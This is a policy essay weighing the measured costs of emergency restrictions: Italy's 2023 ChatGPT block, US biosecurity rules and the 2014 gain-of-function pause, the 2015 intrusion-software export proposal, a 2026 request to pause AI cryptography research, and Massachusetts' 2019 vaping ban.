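Companies that sell VPNs claimed much larger increases than the search data showed. Both figures could be right, because a seller that had few sign-ups before the block can report a large percentage increase from a small number of new customers. For example, a company whose daily sign-ups in Italy rose from 100 to 500 could advertise a 400 percent increase, though that is only 400 more people a day. Sellers also profit from the impression that everyone is buying a VPN. To estimate how many people get around a block, an official would need to know what share of former ChatGPT users still reached it, which neither searches nor sign-ups measure.

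*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* attributes the brief drop in releases mainly to the time people spent looking for workarounds. If so, a few days' notice might have prevented much of the drop, but it would also have let more people evade the block. *Beyond Code*, however, reports that workarounds and switching to other AI models probably had little effect on its results.

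Italians had fewer legal substitutes for ChatGPT than *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* suggests. It lists Google's Bard among the chatbots they could still use, but Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that Bard did not launch in the European Union until July.

### Investors and analysts

Bertomeu and his colleagues matched 228 listed Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe and compared their share prices to see whether the block hurt companies whose work ChatGPT could do or assist. Shares in Italian information and professional services companies lost 8.7 percent relative to their European counterparts over the four weeks. Small and young companies also did worse than large and old ones. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly, possibly because some companies gained when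 their rivals lost a useful tool.

The 8.7 percent is too large to be lost work alone. A company worth fifteen years of its profits would lose only about 0.6 percent of its value if it earned nothing for a month, and the block did not wipe out any company's profits. Investors may have feared that Italy would keep restricting AI. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest something like this because the shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, but a decline with some other cause might not have reversed either. The estimate gives large companies more weight, so bad news at a few of them could have had a big effect. A placebo test using a 2022 warning about Italy's credit rating found no similar drop, which makes a general weakness of these companies less likely but doesn't rule out other news from April 2023.

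The evidence on financial analysts is better because it compares analysts who covered the same company. During the block, those in Italy became 10.9 percent less likely to issue a forecast than those abroad. News about the company would have reached both groups, so it can't easily explain the difference.

Bid-ask spreads also widened. The spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers for a share and the lowest price a seller accepts. It is a cost to anyone who trades, and it tends to grow when some traders fear that others know more. The increase was smaller for companies with more foreign investors, who still had access to ChatGPT. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the version published two years later, concentrates on these effects. It adds that signs of AI-written text in Italian analysts' reports became less common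 during the block and that forecasts became less accurate. This suggests that analysts had been using ChatGPT and that not all of them had found a workaround.

Other researchers have used the block to study narrower questions. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) examines how many product reviews people write, and *Impact Evaluation on the European Privacy Laws governing generative-AI models* (Kikuchi, 2024) looks for traces of the block in internet censorship data.

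### What an official would conclude from each study

An official planning another block could get very different advice depending on which study was at hand.

| Study | What it measured | What it would suggest on its own |
|---|---|---|
| *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* | Software releases in the first days | The cost is high for two days and then disappears, so a long block costs little more than a short one |
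| *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* | Daily activity over four workdays | A block costs very little and may even help beginners |
| *Beyond Code* | Weekly activity over sixteen weeks | A block has a moderate cost that continues while it lasts, especially for beginners |
| Bertomeu and colleagues, on share prices | Value of listed companies over four weeks | Even a short block is very expensive for companies that could use AI |
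| Bertomeu and colleagues, on analysts and trading | Forecasts and bid-ask spreads | Blocks harm financial markets, which a survey of developers would miss |

*Beyond Code* is the best guide to the output lost during a block of several weeks, because it is the only study of developers that covers the whole period. A loss of 6.4 percent over twenty workdays equals a little more than one day's work per developer. Applying that figure to everyone in Italy would overstate the loss, since most people had never used ChatGPT at work and open-source programmers were unusually likely to have done so. Adding the share-price result to it would count some of the loss twice.

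None of these studies measured what the block achieved for privacy. Bertomeu says in *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) that the results "demonstrate what can go wrong when regulators skip these fundamental steps", meaning cost-benefit analysis and public input. The results do show that the block had costs the authority could have considered, but whether it was a mistake also depends on the value of the opt-out forms and notices, and on how much later OpenAI would have introduced them without a block.

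### Later blocks of chatbots

Governments have blocked other chatbots since. In early 2025 the Italian authority restricted the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that had gained millions of downloads within days, according to Garante Privacy (2026). South Korea restricted DeepSeek the same year, and in 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot, Grok, after people used it to make sexual images of real people. The studies of ChatGPT in Italy do not cover these cases, and their figures would be poor estimates of the costs. DeepSeek was so new that few Italians could have come to depend on it, and they could still use ChatGPT. Counting finished code would miss most of what matters about the Grok blocks, including whether people made fewer such images or just made them with another tool.

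## Research slowed by security rules on pathogens and hacking tools

Developers in Italy kept publishing code during the ChatGPT block, which gave economists data on its effects. Research that restrictions discourage seldom leaves such a record. Much of the evidence about it comes from work on dangerous pathogens and hacking tools, two fields where governments have long feared misuse. Not all of the rules in these fields were emergency restrictions, and some took years to write. But they all limited research for security reasons, and researchers have had time to study some of the results.

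### How a rule stops work that it allows

Scientists who are unsure whether a rule covers an experiment must spend time finding out, even if it turns out not to apply. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018), in *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, collected examples from researchers, laboratory staff and companies working under two sets of US biosecurity rules. They advise that any estimate of the cost of a review requirement include every proposal an institution reviews, even those the rule doesn't cover. For example, if a university spends five hours reviewing each of 200 proposals and the rule covers only four, the reviews take 1,000 hours, but an estimate based on those four would count only 20.

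Personal liability discourages people further. Someone who reports a software flaw may get little more than thanks, while thousands of users become safer. Even a small risk of prosecution can outweigh that reward, so a sensible person may drop the work despite its much greater value to others.

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing, and federal agents arrested him. A jury acquitted him of most of the charges about the bacteria but convicted him on 47 counts, most of them about his research contracts and three about a shipment of plague samples to Tanzania. He received a two-year prison sentence. After his prosecution, other scientists could reasonably have concluded that it was safer to work on something else, or not to report missing samples.

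Delays in granting clearance harm research even when every request is approved. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, needed about a month in 1998 to get clearance for the rooms where scientists handle Ebola. She told Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, that by 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months to start training in a less secure laboratory. Someone with a two-year contract would spend at least a quarter of it waiting. Berger and colleagues heard that some researchers switch to topics that need no approval because of such delays. Switching makes particular sense for young scientists, who need publications to get their next job.

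Many institutions also limited the number of people in their programs for dangerous pathogens and took fewer visiting scientists to save on security vetting. Some closed their programs. These losses can outlast the rule that caused them, because a laboratory that has lost its trained staff can't resume work as soon as the rule changes.

Berger and colleagues found little, if any, quantitative data on these indirect effects. They learned from interviews how the rules discourage research, but they spoke to too few people to say how common this is, and those people had an interest in lighter rules. A count of canceled projects is more objective, but it misses projects that nobody proposed. Researchers can also compare a field's publications before and after a rule, preferably alongside those of a similar field that the rule did not affect.

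### Pathogen research after the anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organizations and two senators, and five people died. The United States already regulated the transfer of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins it listed as especially dangerous. It had introduced those controls after a member of the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, obtained plague bacteria from a culture collection. After the anthrax attacks, Congress made the rules much stricter. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people from having select agents, and a 2002 law required laboratories to register and their scientists to pass a security check.

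The government also greatly increased funding for research on these pathogens at almost the same time as it added the rules, so the effect of either change is hard to isolate.

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, examined whether the laws had harmed research on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. They compared research published before and after the laws, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that can cause pneumonia but is not a select agent, as a control.

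They found growth on several measures after 2002: scientists published more papers a year on both pathogens, more people wrote those papers, new authors entered the field faster, and more organizations worked together. Some scientists had predicted an exodus from the field or feared that a few "gatekeeper" institutions with the right permits would control it. Neither happened, and the US Army collaborated much more than before, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010), an announcement from one of the researchers' university programs. One anthrax specialist told Grant that meaningful research was becoming impossible, but the number of papers was rising at the time.

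The harm appeared in other measures. Author turnover increased, which did not happen in Klebsiella research. The rules may have driven people out, or the new money may have attracted scientists who wrote one paper and moved on.

Collaboration between American and foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax research that did not require live, virulent bacteria. The select-agent rules mainly concern people who hold such bacteria, so they seem to have discouraged research outside their scope. Foreign partners may have avoided anything with "anthrax" in the title, or American universities may have found it simpler to refuse all of it. Dias and colleagues found the decline only in this part of the anthrax research, although Grant's article gives the impression that foreign collaboration declined for both pathogens.

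Before the laws, scientists published about 17 papers on anthrax for every $1 million of US funding, and afterward about 3. Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports that the figure for Ebola fell from 14 to 6. Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said that research had become about five times as expensive for anthrax and twice as expensive for Ebola.

Some of that rise would probably have happened without any new rules. Suppose a field receives $2 million a year and publishes 34 papers, then receives $20 million and publishes 60. Its papers per $1 million have fallen from 17 to 3, even though its output has nearly doubled. The extra money may have gone to less promising projects, new buildings, or vaccine development, which produces few papers. Papers also appear years after the grants that paid for them, so a sudden increase in funding temporarily lowers the ratio.

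The interviews give a rough idea of how much the rules contributed. Some researchers told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. If that was typical, and salaries were the main expense, paperwork would have halved the number of papers per dollar. Halving would take Ebola from 14 to 7, which is most of the actual fall, and anthrax from 17 to 8.5, with the rest of the fall needing another cause. Guards, cameras and walls also took money from research, but the fivefold increase in the cost of an anthrax paper is probably too large to attribute to the rules alone.

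Klebsiella can't settle the question because it was not part of the biodefense boom. A better comparison would be a pathogen that received the new money but was not on the list. There may be few of these, because the government directed both funding and regulation at the pathogens it considered dangerous.

The scientists who handle these pathogens also develop the vaccines and treatments for them. *Pathogen Security* cites an argument by Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the rules may hinder this work and leave society more vulnerable to a biological attack, which is the danger the rules are meant to reduce.

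No one knows how much the rules reduced the risk of theft or misuse. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's infectious disease laboratory for about thirty years, sent the 2001 letters. He would presumably have passed the background checks introduced in 2002. Those checks were more useful against outsiders, such as the man who had obtained the plague bacteria.

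### The 2014 pause on virus experiments

In 2012 two research groups reported that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Scientists call such experiments gain-of-function research because they give a virus a new or stronger ability. The experiments led to a yearlong moratorium on work of this kind, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In 2014, US government laboratories had a series of accidents, including one in which staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of colleagues to live anthrax.

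On October 17, 2014, the White House stopped new funding for research likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more able to spread among them through the air. Laboratory accidents had made the government reconsider whether such research was worth its risks, according to *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* from the National Institutes of Health, which funds most US medical research.

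The pause covered any influenza virus, not just the deadliest strains. Scientists under government contracts had to stop, while those with grants were asked to stop voluntarily, according to HHS, the health department. A scientist who hopes for another grant from the same agency will find it hard to refuse. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed.

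NIH director Francis Collins later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The MERS exemptions came within about two months. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so scientists were adapting the virus to infect them in order to test drugs and vaccines. The wording of the pause covered this work because it makes the virus more harmful to a mammal, but the government had a very different danger in mind, a virus that spreads more easily among people.

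NIH was already funding these projects and had descriptions of all of them, so someone could have read the 21 files before the announcement and found at least some of the exceptions. Few emergency restrictions can be checked this easily, because the government usually doesn't know the people they affect.

The stopped work was gain-of-function research, which helps officials judge which viruses could cause a pandemic, prepare for one and develop treatments, according to HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014). For example, a laboratory that knows which mutations let bird flu spread between mammals can look for them in samples from farms.

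Critics doubted that these benefits were large. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, called the pause "really excellent news" and considered it common sense to deliberate before acting. He later argued that the ferret experiments had done almost nothing to prepare the world for a pandemic, while risking an accidental one. If he is right, society lost little from the pause, though it frustrated the scientists. Counting stopped projects can't settle this disagreement, because it gives equal weight to a project that would have led to a vaccine and one that would have produced nothing useful.

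In October 2014, the government's review was due to end the following year, according to BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014). An official who expected all 21 projects to stop for a year would have forecast a loss of 21 project-years. The pause lasted until December 2017, a little over three years. The eleven projects without exceptions lost at most 35 project-years in total, since some grants would have ended anyway, and the other ten lost less. The forecast would have overestimated the number of projects stopped for the whole pause and underestimated its length, so the two errors would have partly canceled out. These figures leave out anyone who gave up on a similar idea before applying for a grant.

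Feedstuffs' *NIH lifts funding pause on gain-of-function research* reported that NIH had lifted the pause and that case-by-case review would replace it. A health department panel would weigh the risks and benefits of work likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus before the government funded it. By early 2019 the panel had approved two influenza projects that the pause had stopped more than four years earlier.

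The best argument for the pause is that it gave the government time to write a narrower rule. The government's biosecurity advisers concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies posed risks serious enough to need extra oversight. Without a pause, the riskiest experiments would have continued during that review. But the government could have stopped only the few experiments that most worried it and let the rest continue. The pause may have prevented an accident, though nobody can identify one, and it's hard to see why the deliberation had to take three years.

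### The export rule for intrusion software

Around 2012, researchers found that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents. In 2013, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict the tools behind it. They defined "intrusion software" broadly as software that evades a device's protections to take data or change how a program runs. They controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technical knowledge for developing it, but exempted the software itself to spare ordinary users.

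On May 20, 2015, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2015) proposed a rule to carry out the agreement and gave the public two months to comment. The same bureau imposed the June 2026 order on Fable 5 without public comment. BIS had delayed the 2015 proposal because it was unsure what the rule would cover. Its review had found only a handful of technologies that the rule would cover, according to Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, and it asked commenters to identify the rest.

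If an American researcher found a flaw in a German company's software, she might send the company a short program that uses the flaw to break in, along with an explanation, to prove that the flaw is real. Under the proposal, she would probably have needed a license, because she would be exporting technical knowledge for developing intrusion software. Attackers could have used the flaw while she waited for the license. Published information is generally exempt from export controls, so she would have had a reason to post the method publicly instead, which is more dangerous because attackers could read it too.

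The same problem arose inside companies, because telling a foreign colleague in the next office about a flaw would have been a deemed export. Security firms rely on international teams to find and fix flaws, and Google warned that it might need thousands of export licenses. BIS had started with a handful of technologies, but it had apparently not estimated how often people use them.

Other countries had interpreted the agreement more narrowly. The digital rights group EFF (2015) pointed out that the British version did not affect "fuzzing" (feeding a program random data to see what makes it crash) or the reporting of flaws. The American text could be read to cover both. BIS published answers to common questions during the comment period, but Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the answers did not narrow or clarify the proposal.

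Many of the commenters stood to lose from the rule. Rapid7 (2015), which praised BIS for listening, sells a tool for testing whether attackers can break into a network. Cisco, which predicted that the rule would make security worse, would have had to apply for licenses. But readers did not have to trust these companies, because they could compare the proposed definition with how researchers report flaws and see that it covered such reports.

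There were also signs that similar rules deterred research in countries where they were in force. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for finding flaws that manufacturers then repair, citing the difficulty of complying with Japan's version of the Wassenaar agreement. That summer a student at Northumbria University in England left working attack code out of his published dissertation, partly because of the Wassenaar rules and partly because of his university's ethics requirements. Even Britain's narrower version may have discouraged some work, though two examples can't show how common this was.

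BIS received almost 300 comments and withdrew the proposal in late July 2015, days after the comment period ended, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*. More than a hundred members of Congress then asked the White House to intervene. In 2016 the government announced that it would renegotiate the agreement itself, as Wiggin's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* describes. In December 2017 the member countries added exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. BIS issued a new rule in October 2021 that took effect in March 2022. Companies can now send most of these tools to most countries without a license, but there are tighter limits on sales to governments such as China's and Russia's.

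Security researchers publicly described the problem within days of the proposal, and BIS had all the comments after two months. The whole process still took almost seven years, because about 40 countries had to agree on new wording and BIS then waited almost four more years to use it. An official with only a day to decide can't hold a two-month consultation, but a few phone calls to people who report software flaws for a living would probably have revealed the biggest mistake in the 2015 text.

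The delay also had a drawback, since American companies could meanwhile sell some surveillance tools that the original rule would have controlled. Many of these products already fell under older encryption controls, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) noted in its proposal, so the gap was smaller than it looks. Nobody has estimated the harm from the remaining sales, so it isn't possible to say whether the extra years were worth it.

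### The 2026 request to pause cryptography research

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US government that their AI models were making faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies believed they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, though they had not yet done so. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked them to pause the work. One fear was that China would steal the results.

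All three companies paused, according to two unnamed sources in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published in early December. VandeHei was less sure that all of them had. The request was not binding, so it falls outside the definition of an emergency restriction. But the companies had seen in June what the government could do to a developer that refused a request. The NSA is also considering further rules, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and early access to any important finding. It is unclear whether these rules would be binding.

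On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. In the statement, they cite with approval an argument against slowing research, but they do not mention a pause.

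That argument comes from Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports care in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but objects to slowing the discoveries themselves. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and she doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few companies. She also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument doesn't depend on which products people buy.

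Her objection is especially strong for the post-quantum standards. Governments and companies are hurrying to adopt them, and AI models could test them before billions of devices depend on them. On November 30 Anthropic published AI-assisted findings about lattices, the mathematical structures that underlie several of the standards. The findings do not threaten today's systems, but they came from the kind of testing that a broad pause could stop.

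A pause makes more sense for the older methods. These are already known to need replacing, and a working attack would be extremely valuable to a thief. Delaying it by a few months could protect people whose systems have not yet switched to newer methods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says the government is right to decide how companies do this work and who sees the results. But if researchers in other countries are close behind, the attack will arrive anyway and American defenders will have lost time.

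The only estimate of the delay so far comes from one of the sources in the Reuters story, who says the pause has set Anthropic back nearly two months. The source adds that some estimates put Chinese AI models just 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, the pause could have used up about two-thirds of the American lead, but only if Chinese laboratories spent those months on the same problems. The extent of the pause is also uncertain. Geo News reports that Anthropic's pause began in October, but the company published its lattice findings at the end of November. It may have finished that work earlier, or the pause may not have covered it.

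Security clearances could set research back more than the pause itself. American AI companies employ cryptographers from many countries, and some of these researchers could lose access to their own results if the government classifies the work. The companies would then have to seek exemptions or give the research to American staff. Even people who eventually qualified for clearance might wait months to start, as in the Army's virus laboratories.

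Researchers have not yet measured any of these costs, and Dias and colleagues' method would work badly here because companies that keep their methods secret publish fewer papers whether or not they do less research. The companies could record how much computing power and staff time they gave to cryptography before and during the pause, and which projects they dropped.

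## Massachusetts' emergency ban on vaping products in 2019

Displacement is easier to measure when a government bans a consumer product than when it discourages research, because shops record what they sell. In September 2019 the governor of Massachusetts banned all vaping products in the state because of an outbreak of lung disease, and economists later looked for evidence that people had gone back to cigarettes.

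Vaping devices heat a liquid into an aerosol that the user inhales. The liquid usually contains nicotine or THC, the main intoxicating substance in cannabis. In August 2019, doctors across the United States began reporting severe lung damage in people who vaped. Massachusetts required doctors to report suspected cases starting September 11. By September 24 it had received 61 reports, of which three met the national definition of a confirmed case and two counted as probable. The national total was 530 cases and at least seven deaths.

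That day Governor Charlie Baker declared a public health emergency, and the state's Public Health Council met to approve the ban. According to the Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Minutes of the Public Health Council* (2019), the meeting lasted 70 minutes and all twelve members present voted in favor. The ban covered sales of nicotine and THC vaping products, flavored or not, in shops and online, until January 25, 2020. A second order made nicotine patches and gum easier to get.

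### What officials knew about the cause

In September 2019, vaping was the only thing all the patients had in common. The department's public FAQ, *Ban on E-Cigarettes and Vaping Products* (2019), gives this as the reason for banning all vaping products. Officials set the ban at four months to give investigators time to find the cause of the illnesses.

By mid-October the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) knew what 849 of the patients said they had vaped. About 78 percent reported THC and 58 percent nicotine, and many reported both. Patients who reported only nicotine were the main reason to suspect legal nicotine products, and their share had fallen from 17 percent at the start of the month to 10 percent. It probably fell because investigators were asking better questions, since people are reluctant to admit using an illegal drug. In Wisconsin, investigators later found that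 five of the eight patients who first denied using THC had used it.

In November 2019, *Evaluation of Bronchoalveolar Lavage Fluid from Patients in an Outbreak* (Blount, Karwowski et al., 2019) reported the CDC's tests of fluid from patients' lungs. All 29 samples contained vitamin E acetate, an oily substance that some sellers used to thicken THC liquids, according to *Review of Cases of E-Cigarette or Vaping Product Use-Associated Lung Injury (EVALI)*. The CDC found none of the other oils it had suspected. In Minnesota, THC products from 11 of 12 patients also contained vitamin E acetate, but *Characteristics of E-cigarette, or Vaping, Products Used by Patients* cautions that other ingredients might also have contributed to the injuries.

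By February 2020, the CDC had counted 2,807 cases and 68 deaths. It then stopped collecting reports, partly because it had identified the primary cause. According to the case report *EVALI*, the CDC linked most cases to THC products from friends, dealers and other informal sources. Those products were already illegal in Massachusetts. The ban therefore removed legal nicotine products from stores, although they were not the main cause, and could do little about the illicit cartridges except scare people away from them.

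### The case for acting first

Sucharita Kher, a lung specialist at Tufts Medical Center, told the council that cigarettes take decades to destroy the lungs, whereas some vapers had needed life support after weeks or months. Benjamin Raby of Boston Children's Hospital expected a complete ban to save lives immediately. Nobody knew which product was dangerous, so a narrower ban might have left it on sale. The national count almost tripled in the next three weeks. Of the first three people to die in Massachusetts, two had reportedly vaped nicotine and the third both nicotine and marijuana oil, so the local evidence suggested more strongly than the national figures that nicotine was to blame.

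The CDC and the Food and Drug Administration told people not to use THC vapes, but the CDC suggested only that they consider avoiding nicotine ones. Neither agency recommended that governments ban nicotine vapes, and no other state banned all of them.

The doctors were also worried about teenagers. More than 20 percent of young people in Massachusetts said they vaped regularly, and a ban would make vaping harder. Youth vaping was a serious problem, but it had been growing for years, and the state later conceded in court that it was not an emergency.

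Nobody has shown how many lung injuries the ban prevented. Vaping-related emergency room visits peaked nationally in September and then declined, as people heard the warnings and some sellers removed vitamin E acetate. Cases in Massachusetts would probably have fallen even without the ban.

### The court challenge

The Vapor Technology Association, a trade group, and Ian Devine, a shop owner, sued on October 4. In his October 21 ruling, the Massachusetts Superior Court's *Memorandum of Decision and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2019), Judge Douglas Wilkins found that the state had 221 vape shops, that the industry employed about 2,530 people there, and that four months without sales might destroy many small businesses.

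Wilkins set aside the medical dispute and objected mainly that a ban on a whole industry is a regulation, and Massachusetts law requires an agency that issues one to consult the public and estimate the effects on public finances, private finances and small businesses. He found no sign that officials had discussed those effects. He wrote that consultation helps an agency regulate "while minimizing collateral damage" and that officials who avoid it can end up in an "echo chamber".

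The state argued that an emergency requires speed. Wilkins answered that the law already allowed for this, because an emergency regulation takes effect as soon as the agency files it. The agency can hold the hearing afterward, but if it doesn't, the regulation expires after three months. Wilkins gave the state one week to use this procedure before he would block the ban on nicotine products.

The state took only four days to reissue the ban. In *Request of the Public Health Council to Approve Proposed Emergency Regulation* (Tucker and Blodgett, 2019), two health officials cited the rising number of cases and the unknown cause, but did not estimate any costs. The council approved the same ban again on October 25, and the court refused to block the new version five days later, according to an order from the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2019).

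The ruling forced the department to write a small business impact statement, which it attached to its *Notice of Public Hearing*. The department estimated from its own price survey that about 4,000 retailers sold nicotine vapes, but it could not say how many were small. A federal database of small businesses listed no tobacco shops or convenience stores in Massachusetts, which mostly shows that such shops do not register in the database.

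The department also wrote that businesses would need no new paperwork, staff or professional advice. That was probably true, but being barred from selling their stock was a bigger problem for shops. In response to a question on the form about milder alternatives, the department wrote that a less strict measure could not protect public health. The statement contained no estimates of lost sales, closures or job losses, and it did not mention former smokers.

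Even the number of retailers is a poor measure of who would suffer, because a gas station can survive without vape sales and a vape shop may not. The department could have made a rough initial estimate from the industry's own figures. According to HarrisMartin's *Massachusetts’ Temporary Ban on Vaping Products Sales to Remain in Place*, the trade group described nicotine vaping as a $331 million industry in the state. If that figure is annual sales, the ban stopped up to about $71 million in sales, though part of that only moved to other sellers.

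Wilkins's ruling affected the length of the ban more than the analysis behind it. The three-month limit moved the end date from January 25 to December 24. Before then, the legislature passed a law restricting flavored products, and on December 11 the council replaced the ban, which had lasted 78 days, with new rules. By their own account, officials still did not have the answer they had been waiting for. "We don't understand what is causing these illnesses," the health commissioner, Monica Bharel, said that day, according to GBH's *Vape Sales Resume With Warning From State Health Commissioner* (2019). Unflavored nicotine vapes went back on sale, but people could now buy flavored ones only in smoking bars.

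In early November Wilkins found that the health department had no power over medical marijuana products (New England Public Media, 2019). The state's Cannabis Control Commission then imposed its own quarantine on marijuana vapes. In December it narrowed the quarantine to products made before December 12 (Cannabis Control Commission, 2019). The commission said that no patient with a confirmed injury had yet named a product from a licensed shop, although the health department had identified licensed businesses with possible links to probable cases.

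### Where vapers could go

At the September meeting, council member Paul Lanzikos asked whether former smokers might go straight back to cigarettes. Raby replied that better access to nicotine replacement would address this, but he gave no figures. A Michigan judge gave the risk more weight in October when she blocked that state's ban on flavored vapes, citing evidence that adults would return to smoking, according to Michigan Public (2019).

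A vaper in Massachusetts had four main choices, apart from using up whatever was already at home.

| Choice | Likely effect on the vaper's health | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quit nicotine | Better | More vapers called the state's quit line, but officials gave no number |
| Buy the same product in another state | Little change | Sales around Boston, including nearby parts of other states, fell significantly |
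| Buy illicit products | Worse, perhaps much worse | No measurement |
| Smoke cigarettes | Worse | Several studies of cigarette sales |

The ban stopped legal sales. *Evaluation of Statewide Restrictions on Flavored e-Cigarette Sales in the US* (Ali, Vallone and colleagues, 2022) compared Massachusetts with 35 states that had no statewide restrictions on flavored vapes, and estimated that sales in convenience stores and similar shops fell by 94 percent. The data left out vape shops and online sellers, and use may not have fallen as much as sales.

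Illicit products were the most worrying substitute. People who could no longer buy THC cartridges from licensed shops might have turned to dealers, whose cartridges were more likely to contain the substance that was injuring people. The ban could therefore have raised their risk of the disease it was meant to prevent.

### Cigarette sales

The largest estimate of displacement comes from *The Impact of Banning Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems on Combustible Cigarette Sales* (Xu et al., 2022). The study used difference-in-differences and generalized synthetic control, a related method that uses data from unaffected states to predict sales without a ban. Cigarette sales in Massachusetts were 7.5 percent higher than expected. In Washington and Rhode Island, which banned only flavored vapes, they were 4.6 percent higher, though that result is statistically weak.

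News about the lung disease could also have driven vapers back to cigarettes. Xu and colleagues looked at states that had announced bans and then dropped them, where people had heard much the same news. They found no significant increase there, nor in placebo tests that treated randomly chosen states as if they had imposed a ban. These results make the ban a more likely explanation.

The e-cigarette company Juul Labs funded the study, according to Filter's *Evidence Mounts That Cigarette Sales Surge After Vape Bans*. Juul had a stake in the result, and Filter's publisher has also received money from the company. The funding is a reason to want an independent replication, but it doesn't show that the method is wrong.

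*Effect of Massachusetts House Bill No. 4196 on electronic cigarette use* (Katchmar, Gunawan and Siegel, 2021) used different data and found a smaller increase in cigarette sales. Sales at convenience stores around Boston rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points relative to national sales when the ban began. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1.3 to +5.9, so the true change could have been zero. The Boston area in these data includes Rhode Island and southern New Hampshire, where the Massachusetts ban did not apply, so a rise of 7.5 percent within Massachusetts could look much smaller.

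Katchmar and colleagues also found that cigarette sales had already risen nationally after the health warnings and the start of the outbreak that summer, so the baseline for estimating the ban's effect should include that rise.

The Xu estimate is large enough to warrant some caution. About 13.7 percent of American adults smoked in 2018, and 2.8 percent vaped in 2017. If those figures applied to Massachusetts, the estimated 7.5 percent rise in cigarette sales would be equivalent to about a third of all vapers starting to smoke as much as the average smoker. The implied share is smaller if we account for the growth in vaping by 2019, and many vapers also smoked and could have smoked more. Even so, it is a large response to a ban of less than three months.

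Studies that run into 2020 cannot isolate the effect of the emergency ban, because Massachusetts introduced other tobacco restrictions that June. It limited menthol cigarette sales to smoking bars and put a 75 percent tax on nicotine vapes, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *2019 Tobacco Control Law*. Cigarette sales around Boston then fell by nearly 14 points relative to the country. Someone who compared early 2019 with late 2020 might conclude that banning vapes had reduced smoking. Mass General Brigham's *Study Reveals Mixed Impact of State E-Cigarette Flavor Bans* describes later research on flavor restrictions in several states, which found less vaping but a slower decline in smoking than elsewhere.

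### How a few smokers can cancel the benefit

Suppose, using an invented ratio, that a month of vaping does one unit of harm to a person's health and a month of smoking does ten. Katchmar and colleagues describe a general consensus that vaping is less harmful than smoking, but Raby told the council that the "safer cigarette" was a fiction. Under the invented ratio, a ban affects 100 vapers as follows.

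| What they do | People | Harm per month |
|---|---|---|
| Quit nicotine | 30 | 0 |
| Keep vaping with products from elsewhere | 65 | 65 |
| Switch to cigarettes | 5 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 115 |

Without the ban, total harm would have been 100. The ban increased it by 15 percent, even though six times as many people quit as switched to cigarettes.

In general, let *q* be the share of users who quit, *s* the share who switch, and *r* the harm of the substitute compared with the banned product. The ban reduces total harm only if

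*q* > *s* × (*r* − 1).

If the substitute is ten times as harmful, nine people have to quit for each one who switches to keep total harm from rising. If it is three times as harmful, two have to quit, and the ban in the example would reduce harm by 20 percent. The same calculation applies to air travelers who drive instead, or to people who leave a suspended AI model for an open-weight one with weaker safeguards.

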